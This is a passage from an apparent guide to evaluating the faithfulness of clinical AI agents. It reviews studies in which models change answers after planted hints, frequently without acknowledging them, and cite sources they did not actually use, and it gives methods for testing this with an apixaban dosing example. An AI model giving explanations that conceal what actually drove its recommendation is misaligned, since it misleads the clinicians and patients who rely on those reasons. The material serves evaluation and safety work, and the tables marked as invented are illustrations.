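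The other cue was the position of the correct answer. The prompt began with three solved examples in which the answer was always B, followed by a question whose answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, so their explanations didn't need to mention position, and none did. Gemini may be a partial exception, because it was right 97% of the time when the answer was not B but only 80% when it was. The pattern may have steered Gemini away from B, which would not show up in a count of wrong B answers.

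*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of hints on 1,804 medical multiple-choice questions. It used seven types of hint, each in two versions that favored different options, and collected about 189,000 responses from seven models. The table describes each type and gives a possible equivalent for the apixaban patient.

| Hint type | What it does | Possible equivalent for apixaban |
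|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Attributes an option to a guideline or standard procedure | "The guideline recommends 5 mg" |
| User suggestion | Gives the user's own view | "I was thinking of 5 mg" |
| Answer highlight | Makes one option stand out | 5 mg in bold in the order menu |
| Questionable source | Cites unreliable information | An anonymous web post recommending 5 mg |
| Structured meta-hint | Implies the answer through structured or background data | A leftover field in the record containing "5 mg" |
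| Evaluation context | Builds a preference into the scoring | A quality score that rewards full doses |
| Prior response | Refers to the model's earlier answer | "You recommended 5 mg last time" |

Without hints, accuracy ranged from 78.2% for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, to 82.8% for GPT-4o. Scores for acknowledging hints varied much more, with GPT-4o at 20% to 30% and QwQ-32B at up to 84%. The two commercial models, GPT-4o and o4-mini-high, resisted hints about 10 percentage points better than the open models, but o4-mini-high often declined to write out its reasoning, so Ji and colleagues could not score its acknowledgements. Hints that invoked a guideline did the least damage on either measure. All seven models are now old, but GPT-4o's high accuracy and low acknowledgement scores are a good reason not to infer one from the other.

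The acknowledgement scores are hard to interpret exactly, because the paper defines them in two ways. According to the text, they cover cases where the model changed its answer. The printed formula instead divides by all runs:

faithfulness = (runs that switched to the hinted option and mentioned the hint) / (all runs)

Under this formula, a model that resisted every hint would score zero. QwQ-32B could score 84% only if it switched its answer in at least 84% of runs, yet the paper describes its resistance to hints as above average. The published scores therefore probably count only changed answers, which is the correct method.

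One of the paper's main findings depends on which runs the faithfulness score covers. For hints about the model's prior response, faithfulness averaged below 10%, which Ji and colleagues consider a safety risk even though such hints rarely changed the answer. If the score covers all runs, it would be low simply because few answers changed. If it covers only the runs where the answer changed, it is based on few cases.

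The "45°" in the title refers to a plot of accuracy against safety. The safety score combines resistance to hints with acknowledgement of them. A model on the 45° line scores equally on accuracy and safety, and QwQ-32B came closest at 43.81°. Buyers can ignore the angle, since a model equally poor at both would also lie on the line. The paper's claim of a universal trade-off between accuracy and safety is weak because it depends on a correlation of −0.53 across seven models, which could easily be due to chance.

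### Deference to the user

When a user writes that the correct answer is B and the model answers B, it may only be deferring to someone who seems to know. Afolabi and colleagues accept that such compliance is unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions. The model may also leave the hint out of its explanation because the user wrote it and already knows about it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes a related objection in its subtitle, that a chain of thought can be faithful without stating the hint.

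Some evidence suggests that models treat authority as a respectable reason. Of the hints that Young tested, models were most transparent about those invoking a professor's opinion, acknowledging them in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of the cases the hints influenced. However, *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

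The objection is right about motive, and it means that the 74% to 85% in the exam study is a poor estimate of how often a stray remark in a chart would change a dose. But the explanation is still inadequate. One exam question describes a boy with recurrent infections, whose correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome. Suppose a model gives that diagnosis, then switches to leukocyte adhesion deficiency when a hint favors it, and cites the infections as its reason. The infections were in both versions of the question, so they can't account for the switch.

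The harm also depends on who reads the explanation. A doctor who typed "I was thinking of 5 mg" loses little if the agent doesn't mention her suggestion. But the pharmacist who checks the order the next morning could mistake the agent's reasons for an independent opinion, when the agent has only repeated the doctor's view and added an argument for it. A fairer and more useful test inserts cues that the reader did not write and may never have seen.

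### Early impressions and other people's conclusions

Real charts contain many such cues, including the order of the information. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations, includes patients who have two equally severe conditions. The paper reports that GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other, although it was prompted not to stop at one diagnosis. Clinicians call this anchoring, holding on to a first impression when later evidence should change it. An explanation is unlikely to mention the order of the findings, so the evaluator has to swap it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

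A model can also be right to let a first impression influence it. A patient's main complaint usually comes first because it matters most. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on emergency triage at five points in the nurse-patient conversation and found that evidence after the main complaint did not improve their performance. Its experiments separate the effect of the complaint's content from the effect of its position, and only an effect of position is clearly a fault.

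Agents can also anchor on their own earlier conclusions. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), evaluators describe a model that kept to an infectious diagnosis through three rounds and never identified the patient's relapsed blood disorder. The evaluators judged this to be anchoring from the transcript, which cannot establish that the first diagnosis influenced the later ones. Testing that would require deleting the first diagnosis and rerunning the remaining rounds. The same method would work for a diagnosis that staff have copied from note to note for years.

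Other people's opinions are harder to judge because they often contain real information. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that the diagnostic accuracy of six models fell markedly when simulated patients voiced biased views of their illness. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), the cues are instructions to the agents, such as "You've already invested significant time into the cancer diagnosis." A senior colleague's note in the chart would be more realistic than either. An evaluator can separate the effect of the colleague's authority from that of the note's content by attributing the same sentence to a consultant in one version and a student in another.

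In a system with several agents, the cue may be a conclusion passed on by an earlier agent. One check in Zhu and colleagues' audit flags a lead agent that reverses its diagnosis without citing new information. This is an easy way to find suspicious runs in a log, although some reversals will be random variation. Replaying a run without the other agent's message would show whether the reversal depended on it.

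*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that stigmatizing language in clinical notes also skewed models' treatment decisions, and that writing out a chain of thought reduced the effect but did not remove it. The models struggled to identify the stigmatizing language when asked to neutralize it, so they are unlikely to mention it unprompted in an explanation.

### Race, sex and insurance

Demographic cues are easy to add to a case, but the results depend heavily on how carefully researchers measure noise. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested models on the same pain cases with patients of four races and both sexes. It compared each patient with a White man in the same case, using the same random seed. In the larger of its two studies, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons survived correction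 for multiple testing. All differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within one point on a scale of 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is less reassuring because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The model and its settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The share of responses giving the White male reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

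Other audits have found large effects. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier study of emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers from five commercial models. They also cite measurements by Bellibatlu and colleagues of how often a clinical agent changes its action when the prompt stays the same. One agent did so in 8.7% of pairs of runs overall, with rates between 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled substances. A 10% change after a gender swap could therefore be mostly noise, but a 40% change would be hard to explain as noise.

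The form of the cue also matters. Training may have taught models to respond carefully to an explicit label such as "Black woman", so Young and Matthews also conveyed identity only through names, using two names per group in case one name had its own effect. For insurance, they cite a triage audit that found harmful changes in priority from a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use, but not from insurance, race or language.

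Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined explanations as well as answers. They added six combinations of race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and compared six models' responses with their responses to the original versions. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. The added text was a crude cue, however, because it often gave the patient's age as 45 regardless of the age in the question. One prompt described the same patient as "a 45-year-old white male" and as a 25-year-old woman with double vision.

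The paper does not subtract the share of answers that would change if the same prompt were simply rerun. Based on the stability figures Bolla and colleagues reported for the same six models and exam, a rerun would change 12% to 24% of answers on average, and a paraphrase 22% to 23%. The 20.3% is within the range for reruns, so these results do not establish that race or sex changed any answers.

GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's explanations with and without the added text, and flagged 3,128 of the 5,400 pairs (58%) for stereotyping. No clinician checked the flags, and most fell into a category called "Other". A flag also doesn't mean that the explanation acknowledged the influence of race or sex. For the woman with double vision, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the explanation "implicitly" linked tumors to white men. To get an acknowledgement rate, Purkayastha and colleagues would have had to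 count how many explanations for the 1,097 changed answers openly gave race or sex as a reason.

An explanation that gave a patient's race as the reason for withholding an opioid would be faithful, but the decision would still be indefensible. An agent might reasonably consider insurance, however, and suggest a cheaper anticoagulant to a patient who would have to pay for it, provided it gave that reason. In either case, a doctor who sees one patient's chart can't compare it with the chart of an otherwise identical patient, so somebody has to run that comparison before the agent is used on the ward. Developers can also look for demographic signals inside a model, but this comparison requires only the ability to run the model.

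### An old note with the wrong dose

An evaluator can detect copying from an old order when the old dose is now wrong. Suppose an evaluator selects 100 patients who each meet at least two of the label's criteria and so need 2.5 mg, and prepares two versions of every chart. One version contains no earlier dose, and the other adds a note reading "continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily", written when 5 mg was correct, before the patient's weight and kidney function declined. The agent runs once on each version, with these invented results.

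| Dose without the note | Dose with the note | Patients | Explanations mentioning the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 69 | 40 |
| 2.5 mg | 5 mg | 28 | 7 |
| 5 mg | 5 mg | 2 | 1 |
| 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 1 | 0 |

The explanations mention the note for 48 of the 100 patients, and a vendor could truthfully report that figure. But 40 of those patients got the correct dose anyway, and their explanations probably describe the note as out of date, as a doctor would want. The dose moved from 2.5 to 5 mg in 28 patients, and only seven of their explanations mention the note. If all seven give it as a reason, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 21 patients would receive twice the recommended dose of an anticoagulant, with explanations that don't show where that dose came from.

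Some of the 28 changes may be noise. If rerunning the charts without the note also moves three patients from 2.5 to 5 mg, then the note accounts for about 25 of the changes, and the acknowledgement rate could be as high as 28%. The run log can identify some of the changes the note didn't cause, because it shows the runs in which the agent never opened the note.

The evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as acknowledging the note's influence. "Continuing the current dose of 5 mg" counts because it gives the old dose as a reason, but "Medications: apixaban 5 mg" in a chart summary does not, because it doesn't connect the note to the decision. An explanation that falsely says the patient meets only one of the label's criteria is more worrying, because it makes the copied dose look like a result of the rule. Software that compares the trace with the chart could catch the error even if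 nobody suspected that the note had influenced the agent.

Two variations are worth running. In the first, patients who need 5 mg get a note with 2.5 mg, to check whether the agent follows notes or just favours the higher dose. In the second, the source of the wrong dose varies between an unsigned note, a senior cardiologist and another agent. The label's rule applies whoever the source is, but a cardiologist may know something that isn't in the chart. If the agent follows her advice and says so, the doctor can at least call her and ask.

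Each test covers only the cue that someone thought to plant, so a good result for old notes doesn't show whether insurance or the order of the findings influences the agent. A hospital's own incident reports are a sensible source of cues because they describe what has already misled its staff.

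## Checking the cited evidence

An agent that copies a 2.5 mg apixaban dose from an old note can cite the drug's label as its source. A doctor who follows the link will find that the label supports the dose, and will have no reason to suspect that it came from the note. An evaluation therefore needs to check separately whether the cited source supports the dose and whether the agent used that source to choose it.

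### How citations get attached

Most agents find their sources by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about cancer treatment using guidelines divided into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens. Each piece is converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system retrieves the seven pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Such a search can easily miss relevant passages. If the apixaban criteria are in one piece and the warning about ketoconazole is in another, a question about the dose may retrieve only the criteria.

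*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems by when they add citations. Some finish the answer and then search for documents that support it, so the citations can't reflect how the model reached its answer. In other systems, the model writes the citations as part of the answer, with the retrieved passages in its prompt. Those citations may reflect what the model used, but nothing guarantees it.

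Designers can add safeguards to either method. In *VeriCite* (2025), the model cites passages as it writes, and a second model removes any statement that the cited passages do not support. *MedTrust-RAG* (2025), a medical system, declines to answer when the retrieved passages lack enough evidence. Citations from the two methods look the same on screen, so buyers need to ask which method a product uses.

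### Four checks on the apixaban label

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, raises three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. An evaluator judging a citation as an explanation also has to check whether the agent's recommendation depended on it.

| Check | What it means for the apixaban dose | What it requires |
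|---|---|---|
| Existence and currency | The link opens the FDA label, and no later revision has replaced it | The link and the revision date |
| Support | The dosing passage gives 2.5 mg for patients with at least two of the three criteria | The passage |
| Applicability | This patient has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, meets two criteria and takes no interacting drug | The chart |
| Dependence | The agent gives a different answer if the label is missing or different | A way to rerun the agent |

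The order saves work, because each check takes more effort than the one before.

Suppose a citation to a drug label passes the checks for existence, support and applicability. An evaluator then removes the label from the agent's document collection, and the agent still recommends 2.5 mg and lists the right criteria. When she adds an altered label under which the patient would need 5 mg, the agent again recommends 2.5 mg and cites the altered label as support. The model evidently learned the rule in training and attached the citation to an answer it already had. Nobody could have discovered this from the original answer, because the link, the passage and the dose were all correct.

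### How often the sources support medical answers

Models without search often fail the first check, which is whether the cited source exists. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of biomedical papers, cites earlier estimates that language models invent 30% to 69% of the references they generate on biomedical topics. Search has removed most of the dead links, so the main weakness now is citing sources that don't support the claim.

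*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements, from a test of seven models on 800 common medical questions. Its program, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and has a language model judge whether the cited sources support them. Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

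Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), by some of the same researchers, covers an earlier version of the study and gives more detail on the method. The questions came from Mayo Clinic's patient pages, the physicians' reference UpToDate, and a Reddit forum. GPT-4, which judged the statements, agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. In one failure, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but the source it cited discussed only biphasic ones, which use lower currents. A reader who checked only that the source was about defibrillators would have missed the error.

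The scoring was also generous, because a statement counted as supported if any source in the answer supported it. A doctor who opens only the link beside each statement may find support less often than the scores suggest.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter task for newer models. They gave each model sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked 222 questions that the guidelines could answer, and required a word-for-word quotation to support every claim. Software checked whether the quotations were genuine, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether they supported every part of the claim. The table shows results for seven of the 14 models, as percentages of each model's claims.

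| Model | With a genuine quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after a search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

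Claude Opus 5, for example, advised a pregnant patient to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The text it quoted supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time. Most shortfalls were like this. For the last column, the judge looked for the missing evidence in the sections the model had already received, and usually found it. So the larger models had mostly quoted too little rather than invented the claim. Explicitly telling them to quote support for every point helped most of them, but a gap remained.

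The judge agreed well with two human annotators, who were both among the paper's authors. But it was given only the question, the claim and the quotation, so its verdicts don't measure whether the advice suited a particular patient. The figures are also not comparable with SourceCheckup's, because SourceCheckup counted support found anywhere in the cited sources.

Agents that search the open web face a harder task than models that receive the right sections. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions that were not specifically medical. Frontier models' links worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80%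 to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring may exaggerate the decline, because a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, and long reports may contain more uncited sentences. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that an agent that consults more sources cites them more accurately.

Evidence on commercial clinical tools is thinner. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, and its chief executive says it provides sources for every query (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched for 10 common conditions and rated about 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but scored argument and evidence lower, at 75%. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere, which limits the tool's applicability.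 *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, an ophthalmology study, assessed whether six systems' references were real and relevant, and OpenEvidence scored highest. However, a real and relevant article may still not contain the claim it is cited for, and neither study checked the claims one by one.

### Atomic fact-checking

Instead of only measuring support, a system can check its own answer before anyone reads it. The method that Vladika and colleagues tested splits an answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense alone and that someone could verify. It has five steps:

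1. The model answers the question from the retrieved guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, the software retrieves seven new passages, and the model judges the fact true or false against them.
4. The model rewrites each false fact and checks it again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the answer with the corrected facts.

The software can then link each fact to the passage that best supports it. For apixaban, the facts would include the patient's weight, the label's rule and the dose. The method checks facts about the patient against the question, since no guideline contains them. If the question gives an outdated weight, such as 64 kg, the check will pass it. A clinical agent would therefore need to compare such facts with the chart instead.

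Medical experts reviewed the results on four sets of questions. GPT-4o performed every step.

| Questions | False facts caught | Flagged facts that were actually false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, also used for tuning | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a tumor board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
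| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The improvement in half of the tumor board answers is impressive, because those cases were the most realistic. But outside the tuning set, the checker missed about half of the false facts, and a clinician who sees a mark of approval beside every claim is unlikely to expect that. The abstract's 80% detection rate for hallucinations is for a different model, MedGemma, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o caught between none and half of the hallucinations, depending on the set, although they were so rare that each rate is based on only a few facts.

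The judging model can also introduce errors. In the tumor board cases, it flagged some correct facts by mistake, and 17% of those became false when it rewrote them. The same model wrote and judged the answers, so it could repeat its own mistakes when judging.

More seriously, the method checks only what the answer contains. If the apixaban answer never mentions ketoconazole, there is no statement about it to check. An evaluator can look for omissions by listing every condition in the label's dosing section and checking whether the answer addresses each one. An answer can also draw the wrong conclusion from true facts. For a patient who takes apixaban for a clot in the leg, the age, the weight and the atrial fibrillation rule could all pass the check, but 2.5 mg would still be wrong because that rule doesn't apply to leg clots.

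The links also have limits as explanations. GPT-4o's first choice of passage was right in 75% of cases. The software looks for a passage only after the model has answered, so a link shows that the passage supports the claim, not that the model relied on it. Corrected facts are an exception, because a retrieved passage led the model to change the claim. The process uses about 10 times as many tokens as answering alone. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which clinicians trusted recommendations more when these were presented as separately checked claims, but greater trust doesn't make the checker more accurate.

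### Citations added to an answer the model already had

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the model also retrieved the document and the document causally influenced the statement. When a model answers from memory and then finds a document that supports the answer, they call it post-rationalization.

To look for this, they copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", from an answer by Command R+, a model trained to cite retrieved documents. They added the phrase to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably just matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

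The paper's abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure for current systems in general. The experiment supports neither statement. It shows that one model readily attaches citations to documents that contain the right words, but not how many of its original citations had no influence. Measuring that would require altering the source the model first cited, a test that Wallat and colleagues proposed but did not run.

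In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models answered general-knowledge questions from retrieved passages or from memory. They chose a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory. Across six open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims with a clear result came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation.

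These rates are low, but they may not apply to clinical agents. The models had at most 14.8 billion parameters, and within one family the rate rose with size, from 1.2% to 13.3%. Abbas and colleagues also cite Mallen et al., who found that models' memory is adequate for popular subjects but not for rare ones. An agent is therefore more likely to answer from memory about apixaban than about a drug for a rare disease.

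Software that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with its remembered answer. That explanation holds in ordinary use, where memory and the label both give 2.5 mg and no support check could tell which one the model used. But it doesn't explain their own result, because their edits had removed the original value from every passage. For one model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, yet the checker rated those claims as better supported, on average, than claims that came from the passages. Three other checkers did no better overall. A hospital that buys such software should first test it on claims known to be unsupported.

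### Deleting, replacing and altering the source

To test dependence, an evaluator can delete the cited source, replace it with an irrelevant one, or alter its key statement, and then rerun the agent. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives a formula for deletion:

score = Pr(claim | source present) − Pr(claim | source removed)

If the agent recommends 2.5 mg in 19 of 20 runs with the label and 18 of 20 without it, the score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the recommendation barely depends on the label.

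| Change to the label | An agent that follows the label | An agent that answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Searches again, declines to answer, or falls back on memory and gives 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| Replaced with a passage on storing another drug | The same, without citing the new passage | 2.5 mg, perhaps citing the new passage |
| Altered so that this patient needs 5 mg | 5 mg, or a warning that the label looks wrong | 2.5 mg |

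Deleting the source is the easiest test to run but often the least informative, because an agent that follows the label when it has it may give the same dose without it. Abbas and colleagues found that methods based on deleting passages only weakly distinguished claims based on the passages from claims made from memory, scoring 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing the source shows whether the agent will cite whatever it is given. Altering the source is the most informative of the three tests.

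Small alterations work best. The evaluator could raise the label's age threshold from 80 to 85 and lower the weight threshold from 60 to 55 kg. The patient, at 82 years and 58 kg, would then meet only the creatinine criterion and need 5 mg. Swapping the two doses would make the label absurdly inconsistent with what a model has learned about the drug. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, one model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.

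The evaluator must also change every copy of the rule the agent can open, including summaries and hospital protocols. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. Runs with the unaltered source provide the baseline, as in any replay.

An agent may recommend 2.5 mg without the label and 5 mg with the altered label. It didn't need the label to arrive at 2.5 mg, but it would have followed a different label. That is a good result for a hospital because the agent will probably follow the next revision too. An agent that recommends 2.5 mg regardless of what the label contains is likely to keep applying the old rule after the label changes.

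### When the source contradicts what the model learned

Following a source is dangerous when the source is wrong. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the models repeated the planted falsehood in at least 84% of claims with a clear result. A clinical agent that behaved this way would repeat a wrong dose from an outdated protocol and cite the protocol accurately.

Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in one family, responded more usefully in about a quarter of cases. It reported the value in the passage, gave the value it had learned in training, and said the source seemed wrong. The other models almost never did this. An apixaban agent might similarly report that the hospital's protocol sets the weight threshold at 50 kg while the FDA label uses 60 kg, and leave the doctor to resolve the difference.

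The medical evidence is less direct. In the exam study by Afolabi and colleagues, the wrong hints that misled models came with the question, not from a retrieved document, and offered no evidence. Zhan and colleagues introduced faulty tool results, which are closer to retrieval, but did not measure whether agents preferred a false result to their own knowledge. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models were often poor at rejecting unsupported medical claims, in a small test with 17 hypotheses. A hospital that wants to know how its agent handles a wrong guideline should add one to a test copy of its documents.

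### An audit of 20 claims

Suppose an evaluator checks 20 cited claims from an agent's answers about anticoagulants and drops any claim as soon as it fails a check. The results are invented.

| Check | Claims tested | Claims passed | Reasons for failure | Passed, as a share of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and currency | 20 | 18 | One dead link, one label since replaced | 90% |
| Support | 18 | 14 | Two details missing from the passage, one "may" turned into "should", one passage about another drug | 70% |
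| Applicability | 14 | 11 | Two passages on treating a clot, one on patients with an artificial heart valve | 55% |
| Dependence | 11 | 4 | Seven claims unchanged when the evaluator altered the source | 20% |

A vendor could truthfully report that 90% of the citations were valid, or that 78% of the valid ones supported their claims. A hospital that wants doctors to be able to verify the advice should look at the 55% instead, and a developer who wants to know whether the agent uses its sources should look at the four out of 11.

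Suppose the four dependent claims are three values from patients' charts and one rule from a local protocol. Real audits will probably show a similar pattern, because no model can have learned a given patient's creatinine in training, while the apixaban criteria probably appeared many times in most models' training data. The evaluator should report chart citations and guideline citations separately. Otherwise, a long list of laboratory values could make an agent appear to depend on guidelines it didn't need.

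Twenty claims are too few for a purchasing decision, because the 95% interval around the 70% runs from about 48% to 85%. The interval would be wider if several claims came from the same answer, since they may share a mistake.

### What a supported citation is worth

A doctor can rely on a citation that supports the dose and applies to the patient, even if the agent found it after settling on the dose. Doctors often remember a dose, look it up to be sure, and cite the reference, and nobody calls the citation dishonest. But a doctor who found a different dose in the label would change her mind. An agent's citation deserves the same credit only if the agent also changes its answer when the label is altered.

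Readers may also infer too much from a citation. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security about its output. Such a check justifies confidence in the claim checked, but not in how the agent reaches its answers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the belief that a cited document influenced the statement as a critical, unverified assumption.

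The assumption matters most when no label settles the answer and the sources disagree. Suppose a patient has had a bleed in the brain, and the doctor asks whether to restart apixaban. An agent that has already settled on an answer, perhaps from a remark in a colleague's note, can probably find three papers that support it. The doctor could confirm all three citations without learning that other papers reach the opposite conclusion, or that the agent's answer came from the note. She would also need to see the papers the agent retrieved but did not cite. The run log records these, but it won't include papers the agent never searched for.

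## Attributing the recommendation to inputs and internal components

An evaluator who alters the label or the chart learns whether the apixaban dose depends on them, but not how much each finding contributes or what happens inside the model. Input attributions address each finding's contribution, and internal attributions address what happens inside the model. A vendor may also call a heat map of attention weights an "attribution", but these maps are easy to produce and are much weaker evidence than input or internal attributions.

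### Why attention weights are not evidence of cause

A Transformer computes attention weights for every text it processes, so software that has access to them can display them at almost no cost. As Atakishiyev and colleagues set out the calculation, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The output of the attention layer is then

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

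where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ measures how well each token's query matches every token's key. The softmax turns these matches into positive weights that add up to 1, and each token's new vector is the sum of the values in those proportions.

Suppose the agent is about to write the dose, and one attention head (one of many calculations that each layer runs in parallel) gives the creatinine result a weight of 0.6. This means only that 60% of the weight in one sum goes to the value at that position. That value may be close to zero, later layers may cancel what it adds, and the other heads are also moving information. By that stage, the position may also hold information from earlier in the text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found several cases in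 which a model stored important information on line breaks or punctuation marks. A heat map could therefore highlight a full stop because the model has stored the diagnosis there.

An agent that copies the old order might also attend strongly to the creatinine, because it has to mention the value in its trace. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attention is not a faithful explanation in general. To find out whether the creatinine affected the dose, an evaluator has to change the result in the chart, or the value the attention head passes on, and see whether the recommended dose changes.

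### Integrated gradients

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. To see how they treat the apixaban rule, let a, w and c stand for the age, weight and creatinine criteria, each running from 0 (not met) to 1 (met). A smooth version of the rule is

F = aw + ac + wc − 2awc

which equals 1 when at least two criteria are met and 0 otherwise. The gradient for age is w + c − 2wc. For the actual patient, who meets all three criteria, this is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the same holds for weight and creatinine. A method that used only the gradient at this point would report that none of the three findings mattered.

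Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The baseline patient meets no criteria. As α rises from 0 to 1, all three criteria rise together, so the gradient for age is 2α − 2α², which integrates to 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Weight and creatinine also get 1/3 each, and the three scores add up to the whole change in F.

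With an LLM, the inputs are vectors that represent tokens, so most points on the path from the baseline to the input correspond to no possible text. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals.

### Shapley values

Shapley values need only reruns of the agent on altered charts. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together:

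φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of findings, and the sum covers every set S of findings that excludes i. For apixaban, v(S) is 1 if the agent recommends 2.5 mg when only the findings in S have their actual values, and 0 if it recommends 5 mg. This means starting with a patient who meets no criteria, introducing the real findings one at a time in every possible order, and counting how often each finding changes the dose.

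| Order in which the real findings appear | Finding that changes the dose |
|---|---|
| Age, weight, creatinine | Weight |
| Age, creatinine, weight | Creatinine |
| Weight, age, creatinine | Age |
| Weight, creatinine, age | Creatinine |
| Creatinine, age, weight | Age |
| Creatinine, weight, age | Weight |

Each finding changes the dose in two of the six orders in which the findings can be added, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, although removing any one of them from the actual patient's data doesn't change the dose. If the agent looked only at age, age would score 1 and the other two findings 0. If it copied the old medication order, all three would score 0. Shapley values therefore distinguish agents that can't be told apart by removing one finding at a time.

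The scores still don't identify the agent's dosing rule. Each finding would also score 1/3 if the agent lowered the dose when any one criterion was met, because the first finding in every order would change the dose. The same is true if the agent lowered the dose only when all three were met, because the last finding would change it. The first agent would give too little apixaban to patients who meet a single criterion, and the second would give too much to patients who meet two, yet for this patient both produce the same scores as an agent that follows the label. The evaluator should therefore check the eight doses used to calculate the scores as well as the scores.

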